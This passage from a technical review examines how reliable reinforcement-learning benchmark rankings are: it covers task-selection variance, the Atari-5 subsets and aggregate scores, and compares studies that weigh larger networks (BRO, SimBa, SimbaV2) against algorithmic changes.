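Rankings from different data sources agree poorly mostly because each group contains few datasets. Random groups of the same sizes had an average tau of only about 0.26, which means they agreed on about 28 of 45 pairs of algorithms. Grouping by source lowered agreement by about two more pairs. Part of that drop may come from the tasks, because all the locomotion datasets came from agents trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that rankings from four to eight datasets carry over poorly to other datasets, and weaker evidence that human and machine data favour different algorithms.

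### Why a narrow interval gives no protection

A stratified bootstrap interval leaves out the variation that comes from choosing the tasks. Suppose a researcher draws M tasks at random from a large population and trains two methods N times on each. If the true difference between the methods has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ across tasks, and runs on one task have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the variance of the average difference is

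$$V = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{MN}.$$

The bootstrap interval reflects only the second term. Extra runs shrink that term towards zero, but they don't affect the first.

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.2 on 60% of a population of tasks and loses by 0.2 on the rest. A suite of ten tasks with the same proportions has a true average difference of 0.04 in A's favour. With ten runs per task and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero. But if only four of the ten tasks favoured A, the interval would be about −0.07 to −0.01, and B would be the clear winner. About 17% of random ten-task suites have a true average that favours B, and more runs would only narrow the interval around that misleading result.

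Rankings can change even between two versions of the same task. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained several algorithms on two popular versions of Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used 30 seeds and computed bootstrap intervals from 5,000 redraws. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

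The DeepMind version gives the robot an extra joint, uses a different reward, and continues an episode after the robot falls over, while the Gym version ends it. To test the effect of ending episodes early, Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without that rule. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule can't explain the whole reversal. Using a learned model can't fully explain it either, since TD-MPC2, which also learns one, does well on the DeepMind version. A researcher who had used only one version would have had a clear ranking from 30 runs and no sign that it didn't hold for a nearly identical robot.

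### Smaller suites that predict the full score

Choosing games by a fixed procedure is one way to avoid arbitrary subsets. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for the five games that best predict an agent's median over the full suite of 57. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and converted each human-normalised score z, in per cent, to

$$\phi(z) = \log_{10}\big(1 + \max(0, z)\big),$$

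so that very high scores would not dominate. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the full median from the five scores, and kept the set with the lowest cross-validated error.

The best set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Scores on these games typically predict the true median to within about 10%. Atari-10 adds Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid, which reduces the typical error to about 7%. The choice of games matters more than their number. For example, Name This Game alone explained 86% of the variation in the median between algorithms, while the seven games of the first DQN paper explained 76%.

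An error of 10% is small for placing an agent on the overall scale, but it is as large as many published improvements. IQN has a median score of 237% and Rainbow 227%, but Atari-5 estimates them at 215% and 225%, which reverses their order. When Atari-5 was applied to a newer paper's results for four algorithms, the estimates were 19% too low on average, though by a similar proportion for each algorithm, and they reversed the order of IQN and C51. Aitchison and colleagues, who ran this test, recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

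They also prove that no score based on a subset of games can always preserve the order of algorithms on the full set. If two algorithms are equal on every game in the subset and one is better on a game outside it, the score must be the same for both. If the weights are never negative, the score can't reverse the order of two algorithms when one does at least as well as the other on every game, but in most real comparisons each algorithm does better on some games.

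Atari-5 predicts the median score, so, like the median, it is insensitive to performance on the hardest games. It also predicts scores on hard-exploration games poorly, and Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about those games to test on them individually. They advise against using Atari-5 when environment settings such as the time limit have changed.

Chance variation between runs also affects the average score more when the suite is smaller. Cutting a suite from 57 equally noisy games to five, with five runs per game in both cases, makes the confidence interval for a simple average about 3.4 times as wide. Restoring the original width would take 57 runs on each of the five games, which uses as much computation as the full suite.

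### Separate tuning tasks, rank distributions and per-task tables

Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms only on another. This used to be common on Atari, but many researchers now tune and report on the same games. Aitchison and colleagues provide separate sets for tuning, and the smallest consists of Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge.

Tuning and testing on separate games prevents a method from gaining an advantage through settings that suit only the test games. It doesn't make the test games representative, and it gives less protection when games in the two sets are similar. Alien and Ms. Pacman, for example, have very similar rules, and their scores are the most strongly correlated of any pair in the suite. If one were in the tuning set and the other in the test set, a researcher would in effect be tuning on a test game.

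Rank distributions show how uncertain an order is. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs of each method on the DeepMind Control Suite 200,000 times, ranked the methods on each task each time, and reported how often each method took each place. A method that is first in 40% of cases and fourth in 20% has no settled position, which a table of means would not show. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between methods. And because every resample uses the same six tasks, a rank distribution, like the bootstrap interval, doesn't show how the results would change with other tasks.

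Readers can use per-task tables to see which tasks produce a method's lead and to recompute the ranking on other subsets of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues object that these tables are overwhelming beyond a few tasks and often omit standard deviations. Omi and colleagues recommend them as a supplement to aggregate scores. They also ask researchers to list every dataset in the benchmark and to report results separately for each data source.

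### The dispute over aggregate scores

Castro goes further and advises researchers to avoid aggregate results where they can. In Castro's view, the purpose of Atari research is to find out which techniques will work on new problems rather than to produce good Atari players, and an average over games does little to show which techniques those are. Castro would prefer researchers to ask in which games a method improves scores, what those games have in common, whether earlier work found the same pattern, and whether the gains depend on the hyperparameters.

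Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that benchmarking itself is a limited scientific method, mainly because a benchmark can show which algorithm did well but not why. In their survey of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included benchmark comparisons, but only 35% included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works.

They also consider reliable benchmarking to require too much computation. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, treated the results as the truth, and simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 runs per task. With equal weights on all tasks, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow unless there were at least 50 to 100 runs per task. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task.

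These numbers are much higher than the ten or so runs that Agarwal and colleagues found sufficient for good coverage, largely because Jordan and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They wanted the intervals of all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so they divided the permitted 5% error by the 112 combinations of algorithm and task. Each interval's limits then depended on roughly the two most extreme of 10,000 redraws at either end, where the bootstrap is least reliable. A researcher comparing one new method with one baseline doesn't need this correction, but will still need many runs to detect a small difference.

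Jordan and colleagues also examine task weights, because an algorithm can rank first only because the weights favour it. One remedy treats the weighting as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make the selected algorithms look worst, so no algorithm can rank first because of a convenient weighting. This increases uncertainty. With 100 runs per task, the average interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights. Another limitation is that the opponent can reweight only the tasks already in the suite.

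Jordan and colleagues propose *scientific testing* as an alternative, which uses controlled experiments to answer a specific question about an algorithm. In one example, they tested whether exploration methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states that the agent visits often, using a small grid of four rooms. They compared a reward bonus for rarely tried actions with restarting the agent in rarely visited states, with 100 runs of each. Restarting improved the policy across far more of the grid, although no method came close to the best possible values. The experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* that gave a memoryless network a step counter was a test of this kind, since it explained most of the LSTM's lead. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside such controlled settings.

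Aggregate scores are useful because results on single tasks are much noisier. A researcher with five runs who follows Castro's advice and looks for patterns among individual games will find many that are due to chance.

Tables of individual games also make selective reading easy. If two identical methods each have five runs on 57 games, each will lead on about half of them. On the game where the new method looks best, its average lead will be about 1.5 standard deviations, which looks like a substantial improvement. A researcher can usually think of a reason why the method should help on that particular game. Choosing an aggregate score in advance makes this harder, although a researcher can still select the suite, as the JumpStart subsets show.

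Both objections have merit, and a researcher can largely address them by grouping tasks before seeing any results and reporting an aggregate score for each group. If the groups are based on a property that the method should affect, such as how hard a game is to explore, the comparison also tests why the method works. By the sample-size rule, detecting an average gain of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs on one game, or nine runs per game across the seven Atari games usually classed as hard to explore.

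## What aggregate scores show about larger networks and changed algorithms

Several studies, mostly of continuous control, have tried to separate the effect of an agent's network from the effect of its algorithm. They either change one part at a time or train agents with every combination of several parts.

### Sixty-four versions of one agent

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, started from SAC, sorted nine published techniques into three groups and trained every combination. Critic regularisers counter overestimated values. They include clipped double Q-learning and two methods, TOP and GPL, that adjust the pessimism of the value estimates during training. Network regularisers counter overfitting. They are layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input) and weight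 decay (which pulls weights towards zero). Plasticity regularisers help a network keep learning late in training. They are full resets, an alternative activation function and a special optimiser.

Each agent used at most one technique from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. The experiment tested each design on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven from MetaWorld, with ten runs per task at each of two replay ratios, 2 and 16, for a total of 17,920 runs.

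The benefit of this design is that every run helps to measure several components. If $y_{c,n,p}$ is the score of the agent with critic regulariser c, network regulariser n and plasticity regulariser p, the average effect of layer normalisation (LN) is

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{c}\sum_{p}\big(y_{c,\text{LN},p} - y_{c,\text{none},p}\big).$$

The two agents in each pair differ only in layer normalisation, so the effects of their other components cancel. Each side of the comparison has 160 runs per task at each replay ratio instead of ten, which cuts the standard error to a quarter. Nauman and colleagues compare IQMs of pooled runs instead of mean differences, but the reasoning is the same.

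Network and plasticity regularisers generally raised scores more than critic regularisers did. Agents that already had a network or plasticity regulariser often did better without a critic regulariser. Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Resets were the most reliable component at the higher replay ratio.

Layer normalisation's results depended heavily on the task. It was the best component on the two Dog tasks, in which the agent controls a complex four-legged body, and among the top four on the other control-suite tasks. It did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation did best. Clipped double Q-learning also helped on locomotion tasks in the control suite but hurt performance on MetaWorld. A single score over all 14 tasks would mostly reflect the choice to take half of them from each suite.

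The findings did not carry over clearly to agents that learn from images either. With three runs per task, adding both layer normalisation and resets to DrQ raised its return on Hopper Hop from 75 to 167 but lowered it on Acrobot Swingup from 173 to 89.

Averaging over combinations can also hide the benefit of a component that helps only when combined with a particular other one. Weight decay did little for SAC alone but worked well with resets. If a component adds 0.2 with resets and nothing with the other three plasticity options, its average effect is 0.05. The settings for each technique came from the paper that introduced it, and nobody retuned them for the combinations, so GPL, the least reliable component, might have done better with other settings.

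The paper's subtitle calls its result "the Bitter Lesson of Reinforcement Learning", after Richard Sutton's essay on the success of general methods. The experiment supports general-purpose regularisation over specialised corrections to value estimates. It did not test whether larger networks beat better algorithms, because every network in the study had layers of 256 units, and resets and weight decay change how a network trains without changing its architecture.

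### Where BRO's score comes from

Nauman also led the study that introduced BRO, which did vary network size. After a million steps, with ten runs per task for all methods except TD-MPC2, Nauman and colleagues report these IQMs:

| Tasks | BRO | BRO (Fast) | TD-MPC2 | SR-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.945 | 0.878 | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.316 |
| DeepMind Control Suite (15) | 0.836 | 0.794 | 0.673 | 0.487 | 0.391 |
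| MetaWorld (15) | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.769 | 0.303 |
| MyoSuite (10) | 0.980 | 0.876 | 0.775 | 0.538 | 0.276 |

MyoSuite simulates muscles and joints. SR-SAC is SAC with resets and a replay ratio of 32. This more intensive training of a small network nearly doubles SAC's score. BRO (Fast) scores far higher than both SAC and SR-SAC with only two updates per step, the same as the SAC baseline here, but its larger network is only one of the differences.

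Chance variation between runs can't explain BRO's lead of 0.103 over TD-MPC2. Even if scores on each task had a standard deviation of 0.3 and TD-MPC2 had only three runs per task, the difference between the two methods' 40-task averages would have a standard error of about 0.03.

The choice of tasks and training length matters more. On MetaWorld, BRO and TD-MPC2 both score near the maximum after a million steps, but after 100,000 steps TD-MPC2 leads by 0.452 to 0.247. Nauman and colleagues also chose tasks with large optimality gaps in earlier evaluations, citing the TD-MPC2 paper, and copied TD-MPC2's scores from that paper. If TD-MPC2's low scores guided the choice, some of the selected tasks will be ones where it scored low by chance, and the copied scores will understate its performance on them. On seven Dog and Humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 matched BRO's score after about 2.5 times as many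 steps, so BRO's advantage on those tasks is that it learns faster.

To find out which parts of BRO matter, Nauman and colleagues removed them one at a time on ten tasks. Performance fell most when they used a standard-sized critic, restored clipped double Q-learning or cut the replay ratio to 1. Only the first is a change to the network. Optimistic exploration contributed about 10% to performance.

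The reverse test puts BRO's network, BroNet, into ordinary SAC. Across all the architectures and sizes tested, the best SAC agent reached about 25% of the maximum score, while BRO exceeded 90%. Scaling the critic therefore helped only when combined with the algorithmic changes, and how much of BRO's gain is attributed to the network or the algorithm depends on which is added first.

Much of BroNet's benefit came from layer normalisation. A plain five-layer network with layer normalisation had about the same aggregate IQM as BroNet, although BroNet's residual connections helped on the Dog tasks. With the rest of BRO unchanged, the average return on the Dog tasks was 764 with BroNet, 167 with an ordinary network and 74 with a residual network that used spectral normalisation.

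BRO's perfect IQM on MetaWorld is surprising because BRO relies on layer normalisation, which did poorly there in the 64-design experiment. But BRO uses it in a much larger critic and alongside several other changes, so its average effect in small networks may be weak evidence of its effect in BRO.

### Do algorithmic changes matter less in larger networks?

Nauman and colleagues also tested the additions at several critic sizes. Smaller batches, quantile value estimates (which describe a distribution of returns) and optimistic exploration all helped critics with 1 or 5 million parameters but not those with 26 million. Even resets mattered less, since the largest agent without them nearly matched BRO with them. Nauman and colleagues conclude that a larger critic can mostly replace such techniques.

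On those ten tasks, the algorithmic additions seem to help less when the network is large, but the agents were already close to the maximum score of 1. An addition that closes a fifth of the gap to that maximum raises a score of 0.60 to 0.68, but a score of 0.92 only to 0.936. The same additions might still help a large network on harder tasks.

The claim also compares two differences, the benefit of an addition in a small network and its benefit in a large one. If all four groups of runs have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of that comparison is

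$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{N},$$

twice the variance of an ordinary difference between two methods. It therefore takes twice as many runs per group to detect an effect of the same size. Separate intervals for each agent, which is what the paper provides, don't show how certain the decline is.

### A larger critic or more updates

In BRO's grid of five critic sizes and five replay ratios, size had the stronger effect, though the gains levelled off at about 5 million parameters. The more efficient choice can depend on whether arithmetic or time is limited, but in one comparison the larger critic used less of both. With 4.92 million parameters and a replay ratio of 1, it did better than a critic with 1.05 million parameters and a ratio of 15. It ran five times faster and, with the same batch size, needed 31% of the arithmetic per environment step (4.92/(1.05 × 15)).

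Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, turned the question into a formula. They measure how many environment steps an agent needs to reach a target return, and model this number as

$$D(R, P) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{R}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{P}\right)^{\beta},$$

where R is the replay ratio, P is the number of critic parameters and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Each of the two terms shrinks as its resource grows, and $D_{\min}$ is the number of steps that neither resource can save.

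For 13 of their 17 tasks, Fu and colleagues reused the runs from BRO's grid. Their averaged fit for the six hardest of these, four Dog and two Humanoid tasks, is

$$D \approx 539{,}000\left[1 + \left(\frac{0.892}{R}\right)^{0.77} + \left(\frac{668{,}000}{P}\right)^{1.27}\right].$$

Putting BRO's sizes into this formula gives the following values, all relative to the first row:

| Critic parameters | Replay ratio | Steps needed | Total arithmetic |
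|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 million | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.55 million | 15 | 75% | 11 |
| 4.92 million | 1 | 62% | 5.6 |
| 26.31 million | 1 | 60% | 29 |
| 4.92 million | 15 | 37% | 50 |

Enlarging the smallest critic to 5 million parameters saves more steps than raising the replay ratio to 15, and uses half as much arithmetic. Once the critic has 5 million parameters, enlarging it to 26 million saves almost nothing, while raising the replay ratio cuts the steps from 62% to 37%. Size therefore matters more than replay ratio over the whole grid, but replay ratio matters more at 5 million parameters, where a user of BRO would start.

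The formula assumes that the two savings are additive, so it can't be used to prove that they are. On the four tasks with new runs, its predictions for settings outside the original grid were off by 15 to 18% on average. Some of these tasks benefited more from size and others from extra updates.

Fu and colleagues also compared ways of using the same amount of computation. Increasing only the replay ratio took 26% more data than their recommended combination of the two, and increasing only the network size took 11% more. As a starting point, they suggest enlarging the network and raising the replay ratio slightly, but many other combinations did about as well. On one HumanoidBench task, in which a simulated humanoid robot has to crawl, the best combination was unpredictable even with 50 or more runs per setting.

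Batch size complicates the comparison. Small critics did worse with large batches, because they learned more precisely from poor targets that they had produced themselves. Larger critics produced better targets and could use larger batches. For the task Humanoid Stand, the fitted rule for the best batch size is

$$B \approx \frac{1160}{R^{0.49}\,\big(1 + 277\,P^{-0.38}\big)}.$$

This rule gives a batch size of about 110 for BRO's smallest critic at replay ratio 15, and about 820 for its largest at ratio 1. BRO's grid used 128 throughout, which suits the first agent but is far too small for the second. In the sensitivity analysis by Fu and colleagues, a batch between an eighth and a quarter of the best size increased the data needed by 38%. The rule has an average error of about 49%, but it suggests that the fixed batch size held back the largest critics. Retuning the batch size across the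 grid might show larger gains from critic size.

### SimBa and its successor

If BroNet did so little for SAC, it is surprising that *SimBa* reports large gains from changing SAC's network. Its architecture first standardises each input with a running mean and variance. The residual blocks then compute

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)\big),$$

where MLP is a small stack of dense layers. A final layer normalisation precedes the output.

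On the seven Dog and Humanoid tasks, residual connections alone raised SAC's average return by 50 points out of 1,000. Layer normalisation alone added 150, and the complete design added 550. All versions had about 4.5 million parameters, so these gains come from the network's design, not its size. In a separate test on three Humanoid tasks, widening the actor and critic from 0.1 to 17 million parameters improved SimBa but made an ordinary network worse.

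A difference in input normalisation may partly explain the disagreement over SAC. BRO's network, BroNet, did not standardise its inputs. When *SimBa* applied the same input normalisation to every architecture, BroNet also improved with size inside SAC.

The versions of SAC may have differed too. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) repeated the SimBa experiments with larger networks and another optimiser, but otherwise kept SimBa's settings. The listed settings include weight decay and disable clipped double Q-learning, a change that was among the most valuable in BRO. "SAC with a new network" can therefore include algorithmic changes that standard SAC lacks.

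The network also affects which training methods work. Without resets, SimBa's score improved steadily as its replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, whereas BRO's stayed below 300 points at every ratio tested. Resets still helped SimBa, and with them it did better at ratio 8 than BRO did at ratio 10. These comparisons used five runs per task.

*SimBa* attributes the gains to a preference for simple functions, which it measures in untrained networks, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the gains. Across 12 architectures, the simplicity score had a correlation of 0.54 with performance, but with so few points the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.85. Removing the input normalisation raised the simplicity score but worsened performance, which *SimBa* attributes to the way it measures simplicity.

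Layer normalisation doesn't stop a network's weights from growing, and as they grow, an update of a given size changes the network less and less. SimbaV2, introduced by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update:

$$W \leftarrow \operatorname{normalise}\!\left(W - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right),$$

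where η is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. It also fixes the length of the signals between layers, and its weights, signals and gradients stayed much steadier during training than SimBa's.

Over 57 tasks, SimbaV2 with one update per step had a mean normalised return of 0.848. The version of SimBa that used the most computation scored 0.818, BRO 0.807 and TD-MPC2 0.749. SimbaV2 rescales rewards and replaces SAC's value estimate with a categorical distribution of returns. These would usually count as changes to the algorithm, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as achieved without algorithmic modifications. Nauman and colleagues found that categorical value estimates made training unstable in BRO, so the same change can succeed or fail depending on what accompanies it.

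SimbaV2's mean score is 0.030 higher than SimBa's, a total of 1.7 points across 57 tasks, so a few tasks could account for the whole lead. With five runs per task and a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the lead would be about 1.8 standard errors. Lee and colleagues report the headline means without confidence intervals, and they copied baseline scores from the original papers where they could.

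### Does SimBa scale?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that SimBa's performance collapsed as its networks grew, the opposite of what *SimBa* reports. They saw this with both SAC and DDPG on four tasks (Humanoid Walk, Humanoid Run, Dog Trot and Dog Run), with five runs each. The larger networks trained well when they replaced the standard optimiser, AdamW, with one called Kron. Kron takes account of how the loss curves in different directions, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update separately.

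The choice of tasks can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies used Humanoid Walk and Humanoid Run. The sizes differ much more. A SimBa block of width d has about $8d^2$ parameters, so the default critic, with two blocks of width 512, has roughly 4 million. Creus Castanyer and colleagues went up to eight blocks and a width of 2,048:

| Critic | Blocks | Width | Approximate parameters |
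|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 512 | 4 million |
| Deepest at default width | 8 | 512 | 17 million |
| Widest at default depth | 2 | 2,048 | 67 million |
| Deepest and widest | 8 | 2,048 | 268 million |

*SimBa*'s successful test widened the networks and stopped at 17 million parameters. It also found that width generally helped more than depth.

The later study also enlarged the actor, up to four times its default depth and width. *SimBa* found that a larger critic generally helps and a larger actor tends to hurt. However, *SimBa*'s test of up to 17 million parameters widened both networks and still showed gains. A larger actor therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, but it may contribute to one in networks as large as the later study's.

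The learning rate is another possible cause. Creus Castanyer and colleagues kept it at 0.0001 for AdamW at every network size, while Fu and colleagues found that the best rate falls as networks grow. Extending Fu and colleagues' fits for two tasks to a critic 64 times the default size gives a best rate between a quarter and a third of the default. But in their experiments, a rate two to four times too high raised the data needed by only 27%. A fixed learning rate probably can't explain a collapse by itself, unless very large networks are much more sensitive to it.

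Both results can be correct within the ranges they tested. SimBa improves with moderate widening under its default settings but fails when much deeper and wider actors and critics train with the same optimiser and learning rate. To find the cause of the failure, a researcher would have to enlarge the critic alone and retune the learning rate at each size.

Kron's success makes it harder to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the algorithm, because an optimiser is part of how an agent learns. Kron also took 2.3 times as long as the standard optimiser on the smallest network timed and 5.3 times as long on the largest. Comparing the two at equal environment steps does not account for this extra time.

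### Evidence from Atari

Creus Castanyer and colleagues worked mostly on Atari, where DQN, Rainbow, PPO and PQN all got worse as the dense layers after the image encoder became deeper or wider. In PQN, a recent relative of DQN without a replay buffer, the gradients that reached the early layers shrank almost to nothing.

Either the Kron optimizer or extra connections carrying the encoder's output directly to every later block kept deep networks trainable. With both, PQN beat its original version on 90% of 57 games, with a median relative improvement of 83%. Three runs per game are few, but two equally good methods would almost never produce such a lopsided count. The 83% is less informative because relative gains can be large on games where the original agent had barely learned.

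Their tests of alternative repairs also show that one hyperparameter can greatly affect the score. On ten games, raising PQN's learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.003 gave a mean normalised score of 0.16, compared with 0.58 for the full method. Double Dunk lowers both means, with scores of −2.1 and −1.3. Without it, the means are 0.41 and 0.79, so changing the learning rate alone achieves about half the score of the full method. Testing more than two alternative rates might have narrowed the gap further.

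Larger networks have also succeeded on Atari. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a strong Atari 100k agent, uses a larger image encoder. Nauman and colleagues note that BBF was not tested with a larger value network, the part that BRO enlarges. BBF also uses weight decay, periodic reinitialisation and schedules that change its settings during training, so its aggregate score doesn't isolate the effect of size. Mixtures of experts, which replace one large layer with several parallel subnetworks, are another way to use larger networks on these games. Both approaches rely on a design change, which is consistent with the failure of simply adding units or layers.

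A small experiment with BroNet on Atari shows how tuning can change the conclusion. Nauman and colleagues put it into SR-SPR, an agent that combines SPR with resets and a higher replay ratio, and ran it five times on each of three games:

| Game | SR-SPR | With BroNet, same reset settings | With BroNet, best of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −10.5 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Seaquest | 714.7 | 399.0 | 782.0 |
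| Breakout | 24.5 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

BroNet wins on one game out of three with the original reset settings, and on all three with the best setting for each game. The original agent had only one setting, and BroNet's best setting on Seaquest and Breakout gave it a score of −12.0 on Pong, slightly worse than the original network. Nauman and colleagues call the approach promising, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

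### The studies side by side

The main studies differ in almost every choice that affects an aggregate score:

| Study | What changed | Tasks and runs | Metric | Intervals | Baselines | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauman and colleagues, 64 designs | Regularisers, at one network size | 14 tasks, 10 runs | IQM | Bootstrap, for each group of agents | Rerun, with published settings | Steps, replay ratio |
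| Nauman and colleagues, BRO | Critic size, replay ratio, other components | 40 tasks (10 for component tests), 10 runs | IQM | 95%, for each agent | Rerun, except TD-MPC2 | Steps |
| *SimBa* | Network design and size | 51 tasks in the main comparison; mostly 5 or 10 runs in component tests | Average return or success rate | 95%, for each agent | Some rerun, some copied | Steps; computing time reported |
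| Lee and colleagues, SimbaV2 | Normalisation, value estimates, reward scale | 57 tasks | Mean | None with the headline means | Copied where available | Steps; computation reported |
| Fu and colleagues | Critic width, replay ratio, batch size | 17 tasks, 5 or more runs | Steps to reach a target return | None with the headline ratios | 13 tasks reuse BRO's runs | Arithmetic |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Network size, connections, optimiser | Up to 57 Atari games, 3 runs; 4 control tasks, 5 runs | Normalised score or return | 95%, for each agent on Atari | Rerun | Steps |

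The metrics can give conflicting results even for the same run. Fu and colleagues record when an agent first reaches the target, so their measure excludes any later collapse and the temporary drops after resets. A method that learns quickly and then fails would score well on this measure despite a poor final return.

None of the main comparisons has a confidence interval for the difference between two methods. This hardly matters when the difference is several hundred points out of 1,000, but it matters much more for SimbaV2's lead over SimBa and for the claim that algorithmic additions stop helping.

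### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that ordinary networks often get worse as they grow, and that normalisation and better connections can prevent this. Several research groups found large effects when they ran small and large versions themselves, using different algorithms on both Atari and continuous control. The evidence for enlarging the critic before the actor is also fairly good, since BRO and *SimBa* both support it, but both tested mainly SAC on simulated bodies.

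The recommendation to use layer normalisation depends more on the choice of tasks. *SimBa* gained 550 points on a group made up entirely of Dog and Humanoid tasks, which have many inputs, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. A suite with more manipulation tasks or image inputs could give a much smaller gain.

In these studies, the largest gains came from combining network and algorithm changes, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The results do not support the general claim that architecture matters more than algorithms. The 64-design experiment never changed network size, BroNet made little difference when added to standard SAC, and two of BRO's three most valuable components were algorithmic. SimbaV2 changes both the network and the value estimates.

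Enlarging a very small critic, with suitable normalisation, is usually a better use of computation than many more updates per step. Beyond about 5 million parameters, extra updates are the better use in the BRO data, at least for agents that use resets. That threshold could be higher if batch sizes were tuned for larger critics.

The ranking of BRO, SimBa, SimbaV2 and TD-MPC2 is less certain than it looks in the tables. TD-MPC2 was ahead of BRO early in training on MetaWorld, and ahead of SimBa on HumanoidBench, though it used 2.5 times as much computing time there. A baseline can also look far worse than it is because it was tuned for other tasks. CrossQ, a SAC variant that does very well on a set of OpenAI Gym tasks, had an IQM of only 0.042 on the 40 tasks used to test BRO. Nauman and colleagues report that its performance did not transfer, so the score mostly reflects how badly its usual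 settings fit the new tasks.
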